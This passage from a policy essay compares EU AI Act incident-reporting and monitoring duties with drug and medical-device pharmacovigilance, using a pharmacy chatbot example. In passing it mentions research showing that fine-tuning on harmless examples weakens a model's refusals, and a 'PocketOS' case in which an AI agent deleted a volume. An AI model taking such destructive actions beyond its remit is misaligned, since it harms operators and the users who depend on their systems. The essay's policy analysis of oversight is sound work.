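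These laws are aimed at much larger dangers than a wrong answer about ibuprofen. Critical safety incidents under California's law include, for example, a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or a developer losing control of a model that then injures somebody. A kidney injury caused by an incomplete chatbot reply would not qualify in California, although it could be a serious incident under the EU Act. None of the three laws requires the pharmacy to report anything.

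### When fine-tuning makes an operator a model provider

Fine-tuning its model may have made the pharmacy a model provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission expects this to be rare, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that does exceed the threshold only has to document the modification.

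An operator often cannot find out how much computing power the original training took. In that case, the operator can use fixed thresholds instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

The pharmacy is nowhere near that. Suppose its model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it trains three times on 3,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

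6 × 10^11 × 9 × 10^6 = 5.4 × 10^18

The threshold is about 600,000 times higher.

The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Under the guidelines, an operator that weakened a model's refusals by training it on harmless examples, as Qi and colleagues did, would not become a model provider. The developer's documentation would still describe the model as it was before that training.

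The threshold is sensible for its purpose, since a florist should not have to document a whole model because it fine-tuned the model to sound friendlier. The florist or pharmacy is still the provider of its own system. If that system is high-risk, the business has a provider's duties however little computing power the fine-tuning used.

### The duties that come with a high-risk system

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without building one. Article 25 gives this role to anyone who puts their name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A business that used a general chatbot to screen job applicants would probably meet the last condition.

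The original provider then has to help the new one. Since the Omnibus, this help explicitly includes telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it access for testing. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. It is unclear whether OpenAI's statement that its services are not for diagnosis or treatment is specific enough to remove the duty.

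Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including the model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article exempts suppliers of open-source tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even if anyone can download the model. It is hard to see how a developer could make these agreements if it does not know who has downloaded its weights.

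Once the system is running, Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor it. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the system's provider, and then the authorities. It must also keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. If a customer complains three weeks after a bad reply, the pharmacy should therefore still have a record, even if the developer never stored one.

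Article 72 comes closest to a duty to measure failures. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system exists, so a provider that only waits for complaints does not comply. The data must be good enough for the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy.

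However, the article does not mention random samples, failure rates or a minimum number of checks. It says that deployers "may" provide data, and Article 26 requires them to inform providers only "where relevant". A software company that sold an assistant to 50 pharmacy chains could end up with careful counts of failures from five chains and nothing from the rest.

The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced that with guidance, including a template, due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The Commission could use the template to ask providers how many outputs they checked, how they chose them and how many were wrong, which would let authorities compare similar products.

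The last of these duties is to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to notify the national authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The provider normally has at most 15 days to report, counted from the day it, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

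*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty, because the Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 as it did Article 26. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems begin in 2027 and 2028.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. They could do that well, because if five pharmacies each reported one similar injury, an authority might see a connection that no single pharmacy could.

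The reports will not show how often the system fails, though, because they do not have to include the number of questions it answered, and a bad reply that hurts nobody is not an incident. Suppose one missing warning in 1,000 causes a serious injury. A chain whose assistant omits 100 warnings a month would have about one such injury every ten months, and someone would still have to connect the injury with the assistant.

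### The pharmacy assistant in two versions

The chain could build its assistant in two ways. The first only explains leaflets and cannot access prescriptions. It is probably not high-risk, so Articles 26, 72 and 73 do not apply. The chain must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, but the Act does not require it to count or report wrong answers.

The second version reads a customer's prescriptions and advises her whether to take ibuprofen. EU law may treat software like that as a medical device. If the device needs an outside assessment before sale, the assistant is high-risk, and the chain's duties begin on August 2, 2028. The exact boundary is unsettled because the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

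The table shows what the AI Act requires in each case if the chain builds the assistant on another company's model.

| What happens | Leaflet version | Prescription version |
|---|---|---|
| The chain launches the assistant | The developer must supply its standard documentation | The developer must also sign an agreement on information and access |
| 100 replies in a month omit a warning | The chain need not count them or tell the developer | The chain must monitor performance but need not tell the developer |
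| A bad reply injures a customer's kidneys | The chain may tell the developer | The chain may tell the developer, and medical device rules govern its report to the authorities |
| The assistant breaches a law protecting fundamental rights | The chain may tell the developer | The chain must tell the authority and may tell the developer |
| The developer learns of a serious incident | It must tell the AI Office if its model has systemic risk | The same |

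Giving the assistant access to prescriptions creates a duty to monitor it, but the chain does not have to send failure data to the developer in either version. The chain may choose to send the data, and its agreement with the developer could require it, but Article 25 covers only what the supplier gives the provider.

The chain's duty to report changes if another company provides the finished system. If the chain bought the prescription version from a software company, it would have to tell that company about a serious incident immediately, and the company could then decide whether to tell the developer. If the developer itself sold the finished assistant, it would be the system's provider, and the chain would have to tell it instead. This is the only one of these arrangements in which the chain must report a failure to the company that trained the model.

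The kidney injury in the third row would not go through the AI Act's own incident system, because Article 73 limits the Act's reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids making a company report the same injury twice. It also means that authorities looking for patterns among AI systems would have to get these cases from medical device regulators.

The duties may shrink further. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. The parts it can limit include Article 25, which requires written agreements.

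### Whether the party with the duty has the evidence

A serious objection to this division of duties is that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so, as Piernot and Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026). Businesses commonly log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, retrieved documents or settings that shaped a particular answer. A company may therefore keep its logs for six months, as the law requires, and still be unable to reconstruct what went wrong.

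Some of this is the deployers' fault. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act, describes a common belief that keeping evidence is "the vendor's job". The pharmacy can record which leaflet its search returned and which model name it requested. If a diuretic is missing or the leaflet is wrong, the failure is in the pharmacy's own records or software, and the pharmacy is the right party to investigate it.

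A defender of the Act would reply that its drafters anticipated the rest of the problem. Its preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, says that model developers have "a particular role and responsibility" because so many other systems may depend on their models. Developers must document their models, and suppliers to providers of high-risk systems must agree in writing to give those providers what they need. If that is not enough, an authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about the model, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

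This reply works for faults that the developer knows about. If its tests show that the model tends to drop warnings from long answers, a good agreement would make the developer tell the pharmacy, which could then shorten the answers or add a check. The agreement could also require the developer to give notice before it replaces the model. That matters during an investigation, because Article 73 says that until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter its system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The pharmacy could obey that rule and still lose the evidence if the developer replaced the model but kept its name.

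The reply is much weaker for faults that appear only in operators' products. A developer cannot document failures it has never heard of, and operators generally do not have to report them to it. Suppose 200 operators each see the same rare fault twice a year. Each might dismiss its two cases as bad luck. The developer could have recognised a pattern across all 400, but it receives no reports. The power to request information through the AI Office does not help either, because it can be used only once an investigation has begun, and someone has to suspect a problem before that happens.

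The provider of the leaflet version of the assistant has even less protection, because the agreements and the 30-day route apply only to high-risk systems. That provider gets the standard documentation and whatever its contract offers.

The AI Office could improve this division of duties with a fairly small change, because Article 25 allows it to write voluntary model terms for contracts between high-risk providers and their suppliers. Those terms could require operators to report failure counts and developers to warn them about shared faults. A single-branch pharmacy could not negotiate such a clause alone. It could ask for one that the AI Office had already written, although the developer would be free to refuse.

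## How drug and medical device makers learn of harm after sale

A drug company sees little of the people who take its tablets, just as a developer sees little of the pharmacy's customers. Doctors prescribe the tablets, pharmacies hand them out, and an injury may turn up months later in a hospital that has never dealt with the company. Regulators have worked for decades to get reports of such injuries back to the maker. US rules for medical devices even require hospitals to report injuries to the device's maker, a duty that is mostly missing from the EU AI Act.

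### What trials miss

Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, counted how many people had taken each of 200 medicines before the EU approved them between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for ordinary medicines and 438 for medicines for rare diseases. By the rule of three, if none of 1,708 people suffered liver failure, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 570. If two million people took the medicine, about 3,500 could suffer liver failure.

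A harm is even harder to detect when it also happens to people who don't take the medicine. A trial needs about 23,500 people taking the medicine, and as many not taking it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that it doubles a risk of 1 in 1,000. For a risk of 1 in 5,000, it needs about 118,000 in each group. Trials can also miss harms that develop slowly, because the international guideline asks for only 100 people to take a long-term medicine for a full year. If 1 person in 50 developed a problem during that year, there would still be a 13% chance that none of the 100 did. Duijnhoven and colleagues consider 100 people far too few.

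A larger trial does not help if it excludes the patients at risk. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* lists groups that trials often leave out, including people who are pregnant, have other diseases or take several medicines. The customer with the sore back takes two other medicines, so she might have been excluded from a trial of a new painkiller. A developer that has never seen a request containing a prescription record has the same problem, and cannot solve it by reweighting its data.

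### From a doctor or hospital to the maker and the regulator

Suppose a patient's liver fails two months after she starts a new blood pressure tablet. In the US, her doctor can, but doesn't have to, report this to the manufacturer or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices. Once the manufacturer hears of it from anyone, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* sets out what the manufacturer must do.

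The company must decide whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. Liver failure that puts someone in hospital is serious. It is also unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, which are less severe. If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days, investigate it, and report any new information within 15 calendar days of receiving it. It reports other events every quarter for three years after approval, then once a year.

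The FDA requires drug companies to report harmful events in people who used their drugs, "whether or not considered drug related", and a report does not count as an admission that the drug was to blame. Each report gives the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines, the lot number, and whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug. A code replaces the patient's name. If a company fails to keep records and make reports, the FDA can withdraw its approval of the drug.

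The device rules, in Part 803 of the same code, also apply to hospitals. Suppose an infusion pump gives a hospital patient too much of a drug. The deadlines below come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who reports | What happened | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | The maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
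| Hospital | Malfunction that injured nobody | Nobody | None |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and the maker | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunction likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it recurs | The maker | 30 days |
| Maker | Death, serious injury or a malfunction of that kind | FDA | 30 days |
| Maker | Event that needs action to prevent substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |

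Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices do not. The hospital's report can be brief because the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the maker to investigate every event and obtain whatever the hospital left out.

The maker must also report near misses, but the hospital does not have to. If a nurse notices the wrong dose before it hurts anyone, the hospital can repair the pump without telling anyone, and the maker then has nothing to report.

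EU drug law sets reporting deadlines by seriousness alone. A company has 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction, even if the label already lists it, and 90 days to report any other. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes that device makers report serious incidents to national authorities instead of a single agency. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives them 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death and two for a serious threat to public health, and the AI Act uses the same three periods. The regulation does not require hospitals to report, although individual countries may require it.

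### Finding a signal without knowing how many people took the drug

The FDA has received about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates. Many describe problems that the patient would have had anyway, and the reports do not show how many people took each drug without problems. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) used British reports to develop a method that addresses this by comparing a drug's reports with reports about other drugs.

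Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a new tablet, 20 of which mention kidney injury. It also holds 10,000 reports about other drugs, and 100 of those mention kidney injury. The proportional reporting ratio is

(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Kidney injury's share of reports is ten times as large for the new tablet as for the others. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* gives the usual conditions for a signal as a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, is about 129 here, so someone should investigate the tablet.

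The ratio of 10 is not a failure rate, and it doesn't show that the tablet makes kidney injury ten times as likely, because the 200 in the calculation is the number of reports, not the number of people who took the tablet. The ratio would be 10 whether the 20 reported injuries came from 1,000 people taking the tablet (2%) or a million (0.002%).

Unrelated reports can change the ratio too. If the tablet tasted bitter and another 1,800 people complained about the taste, kidney injury would make up 20 of 2,000 reports and the ratio would fall to 1, even though the number of kidney injuries was the same. Publicity can raise the ratio, and FDA training material lists media attention and lawsuits among the things that affect reporting. If news coverage had made doctors five times as likely to report kidney injuries from this tablet, then without that coverage there would have been only 4 such reports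 among 184, and the ratio would have been about 2.2.

In their guidance, regulators therefore tell companies not to use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that companies should instead apply the rule of three to their trial data, which can give odd results. A reaction that nobody had in a trial of 1,708 people could be listed as affecting up to 1 in 570, even if the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

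### How much goes unreported

In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed research on how many drug reactions go unreported. According to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, they found 43 estimates in 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked for drug reactions directly, then checked how many had been reported. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific severe reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

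Reporting rates vary even more in later evidence. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin die. Only 4% of the cases had reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions.

This variation makes it impossible to correct the counts with any confidence. If 94% of kidney injuries go unreported, 20 reports represent about 330 injuries. The same 20 reports would represent about 110 injuries if 82% go unreported, 1,000 if 98% do, and 28 at the Australian centre's rate. Underreporting affects the proportional reporting ratio less. If doctors fail to report the same share of every kind of reaction to every drug, the missing reports cancel out and the ratio stays at 10.

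An operator could measure under-reporting more easily than a drug company can. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 doses used. The pharmacy could likewise compare complaints with random checks of replies. If it estimated from the checks that 100 replies a month were bad, and customers complained about three of them, 97% of the failures would be unreported.

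### Sending the question to the data

To estimate how often a drug harms people, the FDA needs records of people who took it without harm as well as those who were harmed. Health insurers have these records because they pay for both prescriptions and later hospital stays. Since 2009 the FDA has been building Sentinel, a system for analyzing insurers' records without collecting them in one place.

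According to the Sentinel Initiative, the FDA sends a study design to an operations centre led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute. The centre turns the design into a program and sends it to the organisations that hold the data, such as the insurers Aetna and Humana. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and sends back results without patients' names, usually as totals. The centre combines the results for the FDA.

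The same program can run at every organisation because each has first converted its records to a common format. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes three stages of checks on those records: software looks for missing values and for tables that contradict each other, and then staff compare the new data with the previous delivery. New data are currently being added to the records of about 138.7 million people in the system, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, and more than 120 of its drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA decisions or discussions.

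Congress had told the FDA to build such a system, but the agency chose to persuade data holders to join rather than force them. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* attributes the design partly to that choice, since organisations that joined voluntarily kept almost complete control of their records.

### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

In July 2023 the FDA began to investigate reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The labels of the versions sold for weight loss, such as Wegovy (semaglutide), already carried a warning about this risk, based on experience with older weight-loss medicines.

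The reports alone did not settle the question. Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, found that 94 of about 30,500 reports on semaglutide mentioned suicidal thoughts (0.31%), compared with 0.21% for all drugs. The reporting odds ratio, which is similar to the proportional reporting ratio, was 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.77). They found no signal for liraglutide, another GLP-1 drug. They took their data eight weeks after a European review of the drugs began, so publicity may have raised the semaglutide figure. A 2026 analysis of US reports, *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, found no signal for semaglutide.

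Individual trials had too few cases to show whether GLP-1 drugs raise the risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior, so the FDA combined 91 of them, with 107,910 patients. FDA (2026) reports that patients on the drugs had no higher risk than those on a placebo. But trials usually exclude people who are already suicidal, who might be most at risk.

The FDA could use Sentinel to study ordinary patients. It used records from ten data partners to compare about 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had started a different kind of diabetes drug. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm for every 1,000 GLP-1 users followed for a year and 1.22 for every 1,000 of the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The estimated risk with GLP-1 drugs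 was 0.93 times the risk with the other drug, with a 95% range of 0.81 to 1.08, so an increase of more than 8% is unlikely. At the rate among GLP-1 users, about two cases would be expected in a trial with 1,708 people on the drug for a year.

Sentinel also had gaps, because insurers' records show treatment for self-harm but not suicidal thoughts that a patient never mentioned to a doctor. Its main comparison covered people with diabetes, while the warning was on weight-loss products. The FDA did, however, find no increase among people who had both diabetes and obesity. It relied on both Sentinel and the trials, which covered some of what Sentinel missed. On January 13, 2026, two and a half years after it began investigating, the agency asked the makers of Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound to remove the warning.

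### What would carry over to language models

A pharmacy that uses a model trained by another company is in a similar position to a hospital that uses a pump designed by another company. If the pharmacy had a hospital's duties, it would have to tell the developer about a customer's kidney injury within 10 working days, and the developer would have to ask for the prompt, the leaflet and the model version. If 200 operators each saw a fault twice a year, they would then report it to the one company that could connect the cases, provided that the fault injured people.

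Copying the device rules unchanged would not achieve this, because they put the maker's duties on the company behind the finished product. Here that company is the pharmacy chain, and the developer supplies a part. An AI version would have to explicitly require that reports be passed on to the model's developer and cover malfunctions that hurt nobody, because nearly all missing warnings hurt nobody.

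Harm is harder to trace when a product keeps changing. Every tablet in a lot should be the same, so investigators can use the lot number to identify what the patient swallowed. Any part of the pharmacy's assistant could have changed since last week, so a useful report would need a version number for each part. The pharmacy can record most of these itself, but it can't record a change of model if the name stays the same.

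Drug reports also use a shared dictionary, MedDRA, which gives each reaction a standard term. Without a similar dictionary for language models, a database might file the same missing warning as "incomplete answer" from one pharmacy and "medical misinformation" from another, and a reporting ratio would be meaningless. With agreed terms, a regulator could calculate the ratio from complaints alone, without seeing any traffic. If 20 of 200 complaints about products built on one model concerned missing warnings, compared with 100 of 10,000 for other models, the regulator would have a reason to investigate. But it would have to compare similar products, since a model that many pharmacies use will attract more complaints about medicines than one used mainly for programming.

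The pharmacy has better records of exposure than any drug company. It knows exactly how many replies its assistant gave, and a pharmacist can find missing warnings in the text. But these records are worse than drug records for tracing injuries, because the kidney injury is in a hospital's files and no insurer has a record of who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen. A system like Sentinel for language models could therefore count bad replies long before it could count injuries.

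Confidential conversations need not prevent this, since Sentinel's data partners hold medical records and still answer the FDA's questions. The customer-held storage that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 would give a similar program somewhere to run. Suppose fifty pharmacy chains ran one on every question about ibuprofen from a customer with a diuretic on record:

| Model version | Questions | Replies without the warning | Rate per 1,000 |
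|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40,000 | 40 | 1 |
| New | 30,000 | 90 | 3 |

The new version fails three times as often as the old one, and the ratio would be the same if the program missed a fifth of the failures under both versions. If the chains' results were combined into one total, a broken search at one chain could go unnoticed. To avoid this problem, Sentinel's operations centre usually gives the FDA each partner's results separately, without the partner's name.

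Language models have no equivalent of the insurers, who neither made the drug nor prescribed it and so have little to lose if it turns out to be harmful. Operators, by contrast, would be running the program on their own products. Sentinel also reaches well over 100 million people through 13 data partners, while operators are numerous and often small. Cloud hosts could bring many operators together, but a host earns money from the models it would be checking.

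### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

Several recent proposals borrow from medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI, mandatory for some parties and voluntary for others, and called it a critical first step towards judging regulation by data. SB 53, which California passed later that year, is much narrower because it requires reports only from developers and only about very serious dangers.

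*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could collect information and file reports, because the companies that run them may not see the effects of the agents' actions. In the PocketOS case, the agent would have been well placed to report that it had just deleted a volume. Agents could send a regulator too many worthless reports, so the proposal includes filters.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that reports under the EU AI Act go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. (It also says that no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI incident reports as of May 2026, which overlooks SB 53.) The FDA had a milder version of this problem. Its reports were spread over seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA announced that it began merging them into one public system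 in 2026.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes to classify each type of harm by phase, much as epidemiologists describe an outbreak, from rare emergence through rapid expansion to a constant presence. Regulators could order audits when a harm moved into a worse phase. The method already works with public data, but in such data a wave of news stories could look like rapid expansion. The paper also recommends better reporting of exposure, meaning how many people use the systems.

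*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) repeats a more basic objection from earlier work, that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself. Somebody has to work out what caused each incident and look for patterns across incidents, and the AI field has no common set of categories and little practice at this. Device makers must investigate each event as part of their reporting duty, and AI rules could require the same of developers.

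Published counts could also penalize the operators that check most carefully, because they would file the most reports. The FDA lists the quality of a maker's own surveillance among the factors that affect reporting. Operators would have less to fear if an AI rule copied the provision that a report is not an admission. Including the number of replies checked with each report of failures would also help.

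The scope of any duty to report is still in dispute. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* asks which incident reports should be mandatory and how to support voluntary reports of other incidents. US drug companies have a strict duty to report the reactions they hear about, yet most reactions go unreported, largely because the doctors and patients who notice them don't have to tell anyone. The California and New York laws leave a similar gap, because operators and users don't have to tell the developer about incidents.
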